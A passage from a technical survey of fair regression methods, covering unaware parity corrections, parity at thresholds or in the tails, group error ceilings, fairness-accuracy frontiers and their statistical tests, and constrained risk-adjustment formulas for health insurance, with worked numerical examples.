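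The table compares the unaware methods with the earlier aware results for linear regression. Each cell again shows the MSE ratio, then the share of the KS gap that remains, with every method set to its strictest level. FairReg, a 2024 method by Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri, draws predictions at random from a grid.

| Dataset | Aware transport | FAUST, unaware | FairReg, unaware | Guessed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
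| Adult (predicting age) | 1.01 / 10% | 1.06 / 17% | 1.06 / 17% | 1.00 / 88% |
| Law School | 1.03 / 13% | 1.05 / 14% | 1.06 / 13% | 1.03 / 44% |
| Communities and Crime | 1.64 / 17% | 1.90 / 18% | 2.00 / 16% | 1.71 / 27% |

Fair predictions were less accurate without the attribute on all three datasets. The drop in accuracy was small on Adult and Law School. On Communities and Crime, making predictions fair removed a little under half of the aware model's advantage over a constant prediction and roughly two thirds of the unaware model's. Guessing the group left most of the parity gap in place on Adult.

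FAUST and FairReg were about equally good on error and the KS gap. FAUST was clearly better at reducing the Wasserstein-2 distance, leaving 7 to 11 per cent of it, while FairReg left 17 to 41 per cent. FAUST was also faster, taking 0.35 seconds on Communities and Crime compared with 9.84 seconds for FairReg.

The paper's linear regression results on Communities and Crime are inconsistent. A later set reports an MSE of 0.050 for the aware method and 0.045 for the unaware one, which reverses the earlier order. An aware predictor can't be worse in principle, so the reversal must come from estimation error or a mistake in the figures. The aware method has the lower MSE with both random forests (0.037 versus 0.045) and gradient boosting (0.037 versus 0.041).

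In a simulation where the features revealed very little about the group, FAUST's predictions under exact parity collapsed towards the overall mean and its MSE was high. The paper attributes this to the lack of a usable signal about the group. The example with the 100-euro gap suggests that much of the loss comes from requiring exact parity, so a better estimate of Δ would not remove that part.

### Does the model bring the attribute back in?

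The best fair unaware prediction depends on Δ, which is in effect an estimate of the person's group. Divol and Gaucher regard this as indirect disparate treatment, which leaving out the attribute is meant to prevent. Two applicants with the same expected salary can get different predictions because one lists a hobby that is more common in group B, even if the hobby has nothing to do with pay. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova had already observed this in simulations in 2018.

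In the example with three files, parity hurts some members of the group it is meant to help, group A, which has the lower average salary. The prediction for the 40 members of A with file 2 falls from 54 to 50, because their files look like those of group B. They also drop below the ten members of A with file 3, whose prediction was lower than theirs before the correction. The ten members of B with file 1 gain 8.

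Divol and Gaucher prove that if the ordinary predictions violate parity and no file reveals the group with certainty, every fair unaware predictor must tie some people within a group or reverse their order. If one didn't, the same function would convert its predictions back to the ordinary ones in both groups, because both groups contain the same kinds of files. Since the fair predictions have the same distribution in each group, the ordinary ones would too, which contradicts the assumption that they violate parity. The best aware predictor, by contrast, always keeps the order within each group.

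One reply is that modelers may have no choice but to use an unaware model, a setting Divol and Gaucher say remains important in practice because the attribute may be off limits or missing. An unaware model also guarantees the same prediction for people who differ only in the protected attribute, which the aware correction does not. Ordinary unaware models already use features that act as proxies for the group, so the objection applies to some extent to any model trained on such data.

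Partial parity can reduce the harm. In the example, file 2 stays ahead of file 3 as long as λ is below 0.5, so the company could remove almost half of the gap between files 1 and 2 without reversing the order of any two files. The theorem's result that the order cannot be preserved applies only to exact parity.

The strength of the objection depends on the reason for the ban. A model that relies on Δ defeats a ban meant to keep people's group from influencing their treatment. If the ban is meant to protect sensitive data, the objection is that the model still computes a probability of group membership for every applicant. The unaware method is easiest to defend when the company would be allowed to use the attribute but doesn't have it.

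## Parity only at chosen quantiles or in the tails

Full parity applies to the whole range of predictions, but a decision often depends on only one part of it. If a university gives scholarships to applicants with a predicted grade above 80, a prediction of 45 has the same result as a prediction of 50. Full parity still changes those predictions and adds error. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, proposed requiring parity only within a range of ranks, such as the top 20 to 40 per cent of each group. In admissions, this would protect the applicants near the cut-off, whose cases are the most contested. Their method trains a new model under non-convex constraints, so its solver may not find the best model.

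Two papers from spring 2026, which share two authors, instead correct a trained model's predictions. Both give a formula for the best predictor, and both methods require a person's group at prediction time. In the first, *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (March), Charpentier, Denis and colleagues point out that regulators already look at only a few points of a distribution. British and EU rules on pay gaps require statistics on medians and quartiles, and American lending audits typically compare approval and denial rates.

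### A set share below a set value

The basic constraint fixes the share ℓ of each group that may have a prediction at or below a value z:

P[f(X, s) ≤ z | group s] = ℓ for every group s.

A designer can choose several pairs of z and ℓ. Setting ℓ to one half, for example, makes z the median prediction in every group. In a second version, the shares only have to be equal across groups, and the optimisation sets their common value.

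Charpentier and colleagues restrict the predictions to a grid of K evenly spaced values. For each person, the best fair predictor chooses the grid value y that minimises

pₛ(y − m(x, s))² + λₛ × [1 if y ≤ z, otherwise 0].

Here pₛ is the group's share of the population, m is the best possible predictor and λₛ is the group's multiplier. A positive λₛ penalizes predictions at or below z, and a negative one rewards them. With several thresholds, each group has a separate multiplier for each threshold.

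The solver finds the multipliers by minimising the dual objective, which is convex. The slope of this objective with respect to λₛ is ℓ minus the share of group s whose predictions are at or below z. The solver therefore raises λₛ when that share is above ℓ, lowers it when the share is below ℓ, and stops when the two are equal. This step requires people's features and groups but not their recorded outcomes.

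In the earlier salary example, groups A and B are the same size, and their predictions average 45 and 55, each with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose the company interviews everyone with a prediction above 60, which is 3 per cent of group A, 27 per cent of group B and 15 per cent overall. The company now requires 85 per cent of each group's predictions to be at or below 60.

The top 15 per cent of group A start at 53.29. Raising someone from 53.29 to 60 adds 0.5 × 6.71² = 22.5 to the loss, so λ is 22.5 for group A. Raising anyone between 53.29 and 60 adds less, so they move up to 60 too. The top 15 per cent of group B start at 63.29, so its λ is −0.5 × 3.29² = −5.4, and people between 60 and 63.29 move down to 60. The table shows six applicants.

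| Group | Original prediction | Parity at 60 only | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 49 | 54 |
| A | 54 | just over 60 | 59 |
| A | 62 | 62 | 67 |
| B | 59 | 59 | 54 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 57 |
| B | 64 | 64 | 59 |

About 12 per cent of each group get a new prediction, and everyone else keeps the old one. The excess error is 1.4, compared with 25 under full parity.

The company could make the same interview decisions without changing any predictions by using cut-offs of 53.29 for group A and 63.29 for group B. Changing the predictions makes sense only if whoever uses them has to apply one cut-off to everybody.

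### How fine the grid should be

Restricting predictions to a grid of K values adds error. Charpentier and colleagues prove that this added error is at most 6A²/(K − 1) when outcomes lie between −A and A, so it approaches zero as the grid becomes finer. If salaries run from 0 to 100 and the company subtracts 50 from each to centre them, A is 50. A grid step of 1 then gives a bound of 150, and a step of 0.1 gives 15. The actual increases in the example are about 0.6 and 0.05. Most of the increase comes from people in group A whose predictions have to move to the first grid value above 60, which is 61 on the coarser grid.

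A finer grid also makes it harder to guarantee the shares. With N unlabelled files, the expected error in the worst group's share is at most a constant times

√(1/N) + K²/N.

This holds no matter how poor the original model is. To balance the two effects, Charpentier and colleagues suggest setting K to the cube root of N. For 8,000 files that gives 20 values, more than 5,000 euros apart on a scale from 0 to 100,000. Their own simulations use 201 values with 4,000 cases each, so K²/N is above 10. A share can't be wrong by more than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for those simulations unless its unstated constant is tiny.

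### Matching everything above a threshold

*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires parity across the whole range above a threshold α. For every value from α upwards, the share of people whose predictions are at or below that value must be the same in all groups. The designer also chooses p, the share of each group with predictions at or below α. The paper's examples are a hospital that monitors patients with a high predicted risk and a housing office that ranks applicants for subsidised homes.

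They treat this as a transport problem in which the groups share only part of their destination. Each group's new distribution has a lower part of its own, which holds a share p of the group, and an upper part that is the same for everyone. As under full parity, the cheapest matching keeps people in order, so the problem can be solved separately at each rank u:

- for u ≤ p, the new prediction is min(α, Qₛ(u));
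- for u > p, it is max(α, Σ pₜQₜ(u)).

Qₛ(u) is the original prediction at rank u in group s, and the sum is the barycentre's prediction. People in the lower part keep their original predictions unless these exceed α. People in the upper part get their full-parity predictions unless these are below α.

With α = 60 and p = 0.85, the top 11 per cent of each group in the salary example get their full-parity predictions. For the next 4 per cent, the barycentre's prediction is below 60 and has to rise to just above 60, because the definition counts exactly 60 as part of the lower range. No exact optimum exists, since for any value above 60 there is another closer to it, so Le Nhat and colleagues add a small margin, 0.00001 in their experiments. The excess error in the salary example is 4.0.

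Like the barycentre method, the algorithm estimates ranks and quantiles from unlabelled files. It needs no grid. For any population and any original model, the expected gap between groups above α is at most a constant divided by √(p_min N), where p_min is the smallest group's share and N is the number of unlabelled files. Quadrupling N halves this bound. Under further assumptions about the data and the accuracy of the original model, the predictions also converge to the best ones.

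A second version lets the algorithm choose p to minimise the error. In the salary example it chooses 0.934, which lowers the excess error from 4.0 to 2.9, mainly by keeping people below the threshold. The share above 60 rises from 3 to 7 per cent in group A but falls from 27 to 7 per cent in group B. If these were risk scores, the hospital would monitor fewer than half as many patients as before. A hospital with a fixed number of places should therefore set p itself.

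### What the experiments found

Charpentier and colleagues ran 30 simulations with a decision tree as the original model and three thresholds at the quartiles of its predictions. Their constraints narrowed the gaps at those thresholds and preserved more of the original predictions than full parity did. As they added thresholds, the KS gap fell and the error rose. The error also rose when they made one group match the other group's quartiles.

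These simulations make full parity look as if it requires especially large changes to the predictions, because the two groups start far apart. Before the predictions are clipped to a fixed range, the groups' averages differ by about 32 points, nearly twice the standard deviation within the first group. The error measure is the distance between the fair and the original predictions, so it doesn't measure how much worse the fair predictions fit the recorded outcomes. The paper reports the same pattern on Communities and Crime (1,032 communities in one group and 962 in the other) for a model built from boosted decision trees.

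Le Nhat and colleagues measured the MSE against recorded outcomes. They used random forests of 200 trees and averaged over 20 random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | Outcome | Cases | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | grade average | 22,342 | white or non-white |
| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate | 1,994 | by share of Black residents |
| California Housing | median house value | 20,640 | north or south |

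On all three datasets, lowering α, which protects more of the range, raised the MSE and reduced the KS gap. As α falls, the results move from those of the unconstrained forest to those of the barycentre method under full parity. Both papers show their results only as plots, without stating how much lower the error is under partial protection than under full parity.

In earlier benchmarks, full parity raised a random forest's MSE by 65 per cent on Communities and Crime, so protecting only part of the range could give a much lower error there than full parity. On Law School, the more reliable estimate of the increase for a linear model was 3 per cent, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

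Neither paper compares its method with the obvious alternative of narrowing the gap over the whole range without closing it. In the salary example, an excess error of 4.0 is enough to shrink the gap between the groups from 10 to 6 at every rank. The company would then interview 5 per cent of group A and 19 per cent of group B. With tail parity, it would interview 15 per cent of each group at the same excess error, so tail parity is a much better choice if the cut-off really is 60.

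### If the cut-off moves

*Wasserstein Fair Classification*, a 2019 paper on yes/no decisions, argues for parity across the whole range of scores because parity at one threshold does not guarantee it at others. *AdapFair* (2024) adds that a threshold that is fair on one dataset may be unfair on another, and that small changes to it can upset the balance between groups. The table shows the percentages of groups A and B that the company would interview if it kept the corrected predictions but moved its cut-off by 1,000 euros.

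| Interview everyone above | Original | Parity at 60 only | Tail parity from 60 | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4 and 31 | 15 and 31 | 15 and 31 | 13 and 13 |
| 60 | 3 and 27 | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 | 11 and 11 |
| 61 | 2 and 23 | 2 and 15 | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Excess error | 0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 25 |

Parity at a single value is lost if the cut-off moves in either direction. At 61, the company would interview no more of group A than it did before the correction. Tail parity still holds if the cut-off rises, but not if it falls. Both methods also leave about 12 per cent of group B at exactly 60, so changing the rule from "more than 60" to "at least 60" would lead the company to interview 27 per cent of group B and 15 per cent of group A.

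Below the protected range, the disparity is unchanged. The KS gap in the example remains 0.47 under both methods, because the largest difference between the groups is at a salary of 50. The remaining disparity matters if someone later uses the same predictions for another purpose, such as setting starting salaries.

A cautious company can protect everything above the lowest cut-off it might use, but the excess error grows quickly as the protected range widens. With α = 50 and half of each group above it, tail parity has an excess error of 13.5, more than half that of full parity. Protecting a narrow range avoids much of this error only if the company is confident about where its cut-off will be.

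Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere, and that an organisation could use the method only to appear compliant. They recommend publishing the chosen thresholds, testing alternatives, checking other measures such as errors by group, and monitoring the predictions after deployment. They also offer a version that protects an interval instead of isolated points. These steps would expose the problem in the table, but fixing it would still require recalculating the correction whenever the cut-off changed. Le Nhat and colleagues likewise warn that a poor choice of α or p can lead to unintended allocations, and call for expert oversight.

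### Jumps at the edge

Like the total variation penalty, these methods concentrate the correction on a few people. An applicant in group A with an original prediction of 53.2 keeps it, while one with 53.4 moves to just over 60, so a difference of 200 euros becomes one of 6,800. This jump hardly matters if the company uses the predictions only to choose whom to interview, since any cut-off separates people who are almost equal. If the company also pays what the model predicts, the jump is hard to justify, and applicants just below it have a strong incentive to polish their applications.

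In a simulation by Le Nhat and colleagues, one group had no predictions in a range just below the threshold, and the other had a cluster of them next to it. They present this as how the constraint works and don't try to smooth it. Charpentier and colleagues warn that their correction can change rankings near a cut-off and create discontinuities and unexpected incentives, but their formula has no term that limits the jump. Le Nhat and colleagues suggest approximate parity in the tail as future work, which could make the jumps smaller because fewer people would have to cross the threshold.

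## Trading one group's prediction error against another's

Parity, whether over the whole range or just in a tail, concerns only the predictions, so a model can give two groups identical distributions of predictions and still be far less accurate for one of them. If the harm comes from wrong predictions, as when a hospital misjudges a patient's risk, a designer has to look at each group's error.

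### A ceiling on each group's error

Bounded group loss sets a ceiling on the error within every group. Agarwal and colleagues write the training problem as

minimise E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] subject to E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζₐ for every group a,

where ℓ is the loss, such as squared error, and each group can have its own ceiling ζₐ.

Suppose the university predicts grades from school marks alone. It counts grades in units of ten points above or below the average, and the marks have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The true slope, meaning the expected rise in grade for each extra unit of marks, is 1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. The noise has a variance of 0.5 in both. If the university has to use one slope b for everybody, the groups' MSEs are

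group 1: 0.5 + (1 − b)²

group 2: 0.5 + (b − 0.5)².

Group 1 makes up 90 per cent of the applicants, so the lowest overall MSE is at b = 0.95, close to group 1's own slope. The table shows what happens as the university lowers a common ceiling.

| Ceiling ζ | Slope | MSE, group 1 | MSE, group 2 | Overall MSE, relative to no ceiling | Weight of each person in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.503 | 0.703 | 1 | 1 |
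| 0.65 | 0.887 | 0.513 | 0.650 | 1.01 | 2.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.816 | 0.534 | 0.600 | 1.03 | 5.2 |
| 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 1.08 | 9 |
| lower | none | | | | |

The last column shows how the method works. It is the parity reduction again, but with only one multiplier μₐ per group and no grid of thresholds. Each retraining minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ + Σₐ (μₐ/nₐ) × (sum of ℓᵢ over group a),

where ℓᵢ is person i's loss, n is the number of people and nₐ is the number in group a. This is ordinary regression in which a person in group a has the weight 1/n + μₐ/nₐ. With 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in group 2, a ceiling of 0.60 leads to a multiplier of about 0.42 for group 2. Each of its members then counts 5.2 times as much as a member of group 1.

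The algorithm again returns a mixture of models. Here the university can replace the lottery with the average of the models' predictions, because averaging can't push squared error above a ceiling that the lottery meets.

### When no model meets the ceiling

Unlike parity, a ceiling on error may be impossible to meet, so the algorithm checks its result and reports failure if the mixture breaks a ceiling. With high probability, it either reports failure correctly or returns a mixture close to the best one. As with the parity cap, the guarantee is weakest for small groups. Agarwal and colleagues ran experiments only for parity, so they did not measure how much bounded group loss reduces accuracy.

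Whether more data or better features would help depends on the ceiling. At 0.45 the ceiling is below the noise, so no predictor based on school marks can meet it, however many students the university adds to its records. The university needs new features that explain more of the grades. At 0.55 each group could meet the ceiling with its own slope, but they can't both meet it with a shared one. Using the group as an input would solve this, as would a feature that explains why the slopes differ. More data on the same features would help only if the group's error is high because the university has estimated the model badly.

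### Equal errors

A different rule requires the groups to have the same error. With equal noise, the slope of 0.75 satisfies it, and the university has no reason to object. If the noise in group 2 is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best slope for group 2 is still 0.5, which gives MSEs of 0.75 for group 1 and 0.80 for group 2. The errors are then equal only at a slope of 0.45, where both are 0.8025, so both groups get worse predictions than at a slope of 0.5.

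If the university can use the protected attribute, it can equalise the errors even more wastefully. It can give each group its own slope, which leads to errors of 0.5 and 0.8, and then add random numbers with a variance of 0.3 to group 1's predictions. This raises group 1's error to 0.8 without helping group 2. Agarwal and colleagues prefer a ceiling for this reason. Under a ceiling of 0.80, the university would choose the slope of 0.5 and never the slope of 0.45, because minimising overall error rules out any model that is worse for both groups.

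### A frontier with the groups' errors as axes

Some people would nevertheless choose 0.45. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) define a frontier broad enough to include this choice. They plot each model as a point whose coordinates are the two groups' errors. One model dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the errors is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is strictly lower. The resulting frontier includes the choice of a utilitarian, who minimises average error, and that of an egalitarian, who minimises the gap first. Their main analysis concerns yes/no decisions, but they also give examples with squared error.

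The shape of the frontier depends on each group's best model. The inputs are group-balanced if each group's best model gives that group an error no higher than the other group's. With equal noise, a slope of 1 gives errors of 0.5 and 0.75, and a slope of 0.5 gives errors of 0.75 and 0.5, so the university's inputs are balanced. The fairest slope, 0.75, lies between the two. Moving along the frontier always lowers one group's error and raises the other's.

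The inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both models. This happens when group 2's noise is 0.8. The frontier then continues past group 2's best slope, from 0.5 down to 0.45, and both errors rise along this stretch while the gap between them narrows. In a typical case from Liang and colleagues, the features mean the same for both groups, but a hospital records them less accurately for poorer patients.

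In the journal version of *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means only that someone who cares about both accuracy and the gap between the groups' errors could prefer the result. As evidence that some people have such preferences, they cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31 per cent of subjects chose more equal payments that left nobody better off. With balanced inputs, even these people have no reason to raise both groups' errors, because another model would have lower errors and a gap at least as small.

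Some doctors recommend dropping race-based features from medical prediction models, although they accept that these features improve predictions for every group. Whether a concern for equal errors can justify dropping them depends on whether the inputs are skewed. Liang and colleagues examined two popular healthcare datasets and found that one was skewed and the other balanced, although the balanced one was a borderline case in which the two groups had equal errors under each group's best model.

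They also consider a regulator who controls only the inputs, while someone else picks the most accurate algorithm. The regulator can either ban an input or blur it. If the other inputs are strictly balanced, banning the protected attribute is worse than blurring it for every regulator with preferences of this kind. If the attribute is allowed, the same holds for banning any other input that would affect decisions. If the attribute isn't allowed, some regulators may do best by banning an informative input such as test scores.

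### The frontier for linear regression

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney work out this frontier for linear regression with one model for both groups. They note that American lending law is commonly read as forbidding separate models for protected groups. In their setup, the groups can differ in their coefficients (w₁ and w₂), their noise variances (σ₁² and σ₂²) and the spread of their features. The matrix Σ₁ contains the average products of group 1's features (their variances and covariances if the features have mean zero), and Σ₂ does the same for group 2.

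The inputs are balanced if

σ₁² − σ₂² ≤ (w₁ − w₂)ᵀΣ₂(w₁ − w₂)

and the same holds with the groups exchanged. In words, the difference in noise must not exceed the error that a group suffers from using the other group's coefficients. In the university example that error is 0.25, so noise of 0.5 and 0.8 fails the condition, while equal noise always meets it.

With balanced inputs, the designer can trace the frontier by putting a weight λ on group 1's error and 1 − λ on group 2's. The best coefficients are

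w = [λΣ₁ + (1 − λ)Σ₂]⁻¹ [λΣ₁w₁ + (1 − λ)Σ₂w₂].

For the university, this reduces to b = λ + 0.5(1 − λ), and the excess errors are (1 − λ)²/4 for group 1 and λ²/4 for group 2.

| λ | Slope | Excess error, group 1 | Excess error, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.0156 | 0.1406 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
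| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training counts every person once, which sets λ to group 1's share of 0.9. Group 2's excess error is then 81 times group 1's. As λ falls, the gap narrows and then widens again, so λ does not act as a fairness weight like the one in a penalty method. Varying λ also can't reach the extra part of a skewed frontier. The slope of 0.45 would need λ = −0.1, a negative weight on group 1's error, so the designer has to add a separate penalty on the gap.

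Equal weights on the groups' errors can still put unequal weights on their coefficients, because a wrong slope adds more prediction error where marks are more spread out. If school marks in group 2 had a variance of 4 instead of 1, λ = 0.5 would give a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.75. The excess errors would be 0.16 for group 1 and 0.04 for group 2.

### What limited data do to the two groups

In practice the university has to estimate all this from a sample. Take λ = 0.5, and suppose the university happens to get both groups' slopes exactly right. By chance, though, the marks in its sample have a variance of 1.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2. A weighted least-squares fit then gives

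(1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.80

instead of 0.75. Group 1's excess error falls from 0.0625 to 0.04, and group 2's rises from 0.0625 to 0.09. The average of the two rises by only 0.0025. The university meant to weight the groups equally, but it has ended up with the model for λ = 0.6.

Fallah and colleagues show that this pattern is general. If the estimated slope is too high by δ, the MSEs change by

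group 1: δ² − 2δ(1 − b)

group 2: δ² + 2δ(b − 0.5).

In the weighted average, the 2δ terms cancel and only δ² remains. Reducing the slope error from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the average loss 25 times smaller, but the shift from one group to the other only about five times smaller. A designer who monitors only overall error could therefore miss most of the change. In any one sample, at most one group can gain. Fallah and colleagues prove, for a simple pattern of features, that in large samples each group has a nearly even chance of having a lower error than planned.

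The best way to fit the model depends on what the designer already knows about the features. A lender may have application files from every applicant but repayment records from only a few borrowers. It therefore knows Σ₁ and Σ₂ almost exactly, and should run a separate regression for each group and combine the coefficients with the formula above. Fallah and colleagues prove that no other method has a lower worst-case expected loss. In the university example, this method gives exactly 0.75, because it uses the true variances of 1 instead of the values of 1.2 and 0.8 that arose by chance. Its expected loss doesn't depend on how much the groups' coefficients differ.

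If the lender doesn't know the features' spread, it should run one weighted regression on both groups. For normally distributed features, and within limits on the coefficients and sample sizes, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Misjudging the spread adds a second part to the loss, and this part grows with the squared difference between the groups' coefficients.

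### Whose data to collect

The two cases lead to different advice on sampling. When the features' spread is known, the best ratio of sample sizes is roughly

n₁/n₂ = λσ₁ρ₁ / [(1 − λ)σ₂ρ₂],

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the standard deviations of the features, if these are uncorrelated and equally spread within each group. The designer should collect more data on the group with the larger weight, the noisier outcomes and the more varied features. With equal noise and spread, a university that chose λ = 0.9 would take 90 per cent of its sample from group 1.

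When the spread is unknown, the second part of the loss favours equal samples, and its effect grows as the groups' coefficients move further apart. For the university, the effect is small. If marks are normally distributed, a large-sample approximation puts group 1's best share at 87 per cent instead of 90. If the slopes differed by 5 instead of 0.5, that share would fall to 58 per cent. The advice to sample evenly therefore matters only when the coefficients differ greatly compared with the noise. It also assumes that a record costs the same to collect from either group.

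A designer may not want to fix λ before seeing what is possible. Fallah and colleagues therefore bound the error along the whole frontier at once. With high probability, for every λ, the distance between the pair of group errors the designer gets and the pair the designer aimed for is at most

C × Σ [√((d + log(8/δ))/n_g) + (d + log(8/δ))/n_g].

Here d is the number of features, n_g is the size of group g's sample, the sum runs over both groups, and δ is now a small probability that the designer chooses. The guarantee still holds if the university fits fifty models and chooses one after looking at them all. The constant C depends on the unknown population, so the formula gives the rate at which the distance shrinks as the samples grow, but not a margin of error. Halving the distance takes about four times as much data from each group, because the model at each end of the frontier uses only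 one group's records.

### Simulations

Fallah and colleagues tested these results on artificial data with 15 normally distributed features. They fitted models for 50 values of λ and averaged over 100 random samples.

| | Equal samples | Equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes | 30 and 30 | 50 and 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 1 and 2.5 | 1.75 and 1.75 |
| Increase in error at λ = 0.5 | larger in group 2 | about the same in both |

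Collecting the same number of records from each group thus did not protect the groups equally. Both groups share one set of misestimated coefficients, and the resulting increase in each group's prediction error depends on how widely its features vary. When the spread of the features is known, the theory implies that group 2's average increase in the first experiment is 2.5², or 6.25, times group 1's.

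Limited data also moved the results towards the middle of the frontier. When the designer chose a λ near 0 or 1, the resulting pair of errors was closest to the frontier point for a less extreme λ.

In the sampling experiment with known spread, the lowest loss came with 71 per cent of the sample in group 1, compared with 73 per cent in theory. With unknown spread, the best share moved from near λ towards one half as the groups' coefficients grew further apart. These results support the formulas only for data that satisfy their assumptions. The samples of 30 and 50 are also smaller than the 90 records per group that several of the bounds require with 15 features. No one has yet measured the size of the shift between groups on a real dataset.

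### Testing a model against the frontier

Sampling error matters in court as well. In American discrimination law, an employer whose hiring model disadvantages one group can defend it by showing that the business needs it. The challenger can then win by showing that a less discriminatory model would have served the business equally well. Both sides must rely on estimates. If the university tests its slope of 0.75 on 200 students from one group and the prediction errors are normally distributed, the measured MSE has a standard error of about 0.056, nearly as large as the excess error of 0.0625 it would need to detect.

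Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, turn the challenger's claim into a statistical test for yes/no decisions. When randomised decisions are allowed, the attainable pairs of group errors form a convex set, which is fully described by how far it extends in each direction. For directions that point towards lower errors, finding this value is the same as finding the lowest weighted error for each λ. Liu and Molinari estimate these values and how they vary from sample to sample. This lets them test whether a given model is on the frontier and whether leaving out an input is optimal, and estimate how far the model is from the fairest point. The 2024 version requires continuous features, so an analyst has to add a little random noise to discrete ones, such as the number of past loans. A later version (Molinari and Liu, 2025) uses a debiased estimator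 to limit the effect of errors in the machine-learning models that the calculation relies on.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) more directly tests the legal question of whether an organisation can make its algorithm fairer without giving up accuracy, profit or another stated objective. The analyst can restrict the search to algorithms the organisation could use, which matters if the law requires a single model for everyone.

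Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they granted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops tests for cases like this, where some outcomes are missing, and allows fairness and accuracy to be measured with different loss functions.

### Parity and equal errors together

A model can satisfy exact parity and have equal errors in both groups. In the salary example, with the protected attribute as an input and equal group weights, exact parity gave both groups an excess error of 25. The errors can also be equal when the noise differs between groups. If the noise variance were 60 in group A and 90 in group B, the company could raise A's predictions by 6.5 and lower B's by 3.5. Both groups would then have the same distribution of predictions and an MSE of 102.25. The average excess error would be 27.25 instead of 25.

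When a predictor can't use the attribute, it is less obvious that it can satisfy both conditions without being constant. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* includes a case where both groups' features are normally distributed, with different means and with twice the variance in one group. In that case, no linear model except a constant satisfies even the parity condition. The paper then constructs a nonlinear predictor that meets both conditions. Like Divol and Gaucher's predictor, it matches one group's surplus files with the other's, but it does so by the rank of their predicted outcomes and gives each pair the unweighted average of its two predictions.

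In the earlier example with three kinds of file, files 1 and 2 had predictions of 42 and 54, and the most accurate fair prediction for both was 50. The new rule gives them 48.

| Prediction for files 1 and 2 | Excess error, group A | Excess error, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.4 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| 48 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 32.4 |

Equalising the errors here adds 3.6 to the average error. Group A gains 6.0 and group B loses 13.2. The errors are equal when measured from the best unaware prediction, m(x), which leaves out the noise, but they could still differ when measured against recorded salaries.

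The paper advises against using this predictor because it, too, works by guessing each person's group. The 40 members of group A with file 2 now lose 6 instead of 4. The paper instead proposes dropping the ban on using the protected attribute and applying a separate rule to each group.

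## Health plan payments: fitting costs for undercompensated groups

A ceiling on squared error treats a prediction that is $1,000 too high the same as one that is $1,000 too low, but the direction matters when the prediction sets a payment. Health insurers in the Netherlands must accept every applicant and may not charge sick people a higher premium, so without compensation they would lose money on sick members. Risk adjustment compensates them by using a regression to predict each member's medical spending from age, sex and health, and paying more to insurers with sicker members. Risk adjustment also determines payments to Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public insurance for older people in the United States. These plans account for more than $450 billion a year, according to *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025).

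Insurers have a reason to avoid groups whose costs the payment formula underpredicts. If members with mental illness cost $10,000 on average and the formula predicts $8,000, an insurer loses an average of $2,000 on each of them. It can make its plan less attractive to them by changing which drugs, services and doctors it covers.

### Accurate averages instead of equal predictions

Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, measure unfairness by net compensation, the average gap between predicted and actual spending in a group g:

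net compensation = (1/n_g) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), summed over the members of g.

In the example it is −$2,000. Demographic parity would be the wrong goal here. People with mental illness cost more, so equal predictions would underpay insurers for them and overpay for everyone else.

Least squares brings net compensation to zero on the training data for any group that has its own indicator in the formula. An aware predictor therefore achieves this kind of fairness without losing accuracy. But a regulator may lack data on the group, or may worry that a payment tied to membership would encourage unnecessary care. *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) proposes keeping the formula's inputs and constraining its coefficients so that the group's net compensation equals a chosen amount.

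In an invented example, an insurer has 100 members, and the payment formula uses only one diagnosis, diabetes. Each member has a base cost of $4,000, diabetes adds $6,000, and mental illness adds $2,400. Under the constrained formula, the average payment for the 20 members with mental illness must equal their average cost, and total payments must stay the same.

| Members | Number | Actual cost | Payment, least squares | Payment, constrained |
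|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness and diabetes | 10 | $12,400 | $11,200 | $15,600 |
| Mental illness only | 10 | $6,400 | $4,300 | $3,200 |
| Diabetes only | 10 | $10,000 | $11,200 | $15,600 |
| Neither | 70 | $4,000 | $4,300 | $3,200 |

Net compensation for mental illness rises from −$1,650 to zero. But the formula can raise payments for this group only by paying more for diabetes, so it overpays for diabetes and underpays even more for people who have only a mental illness. An insurer could still profit by avoiding people with only a mental illness. Real formulas include dozens of diagnoses, some much more closely tied to mental illness, so they can target payments more accurately.

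### Five ways to correct the formula

Zink and Rose compared ordinary least squares with five alternatives:

- The average constraint requires zero net compensation for the group.
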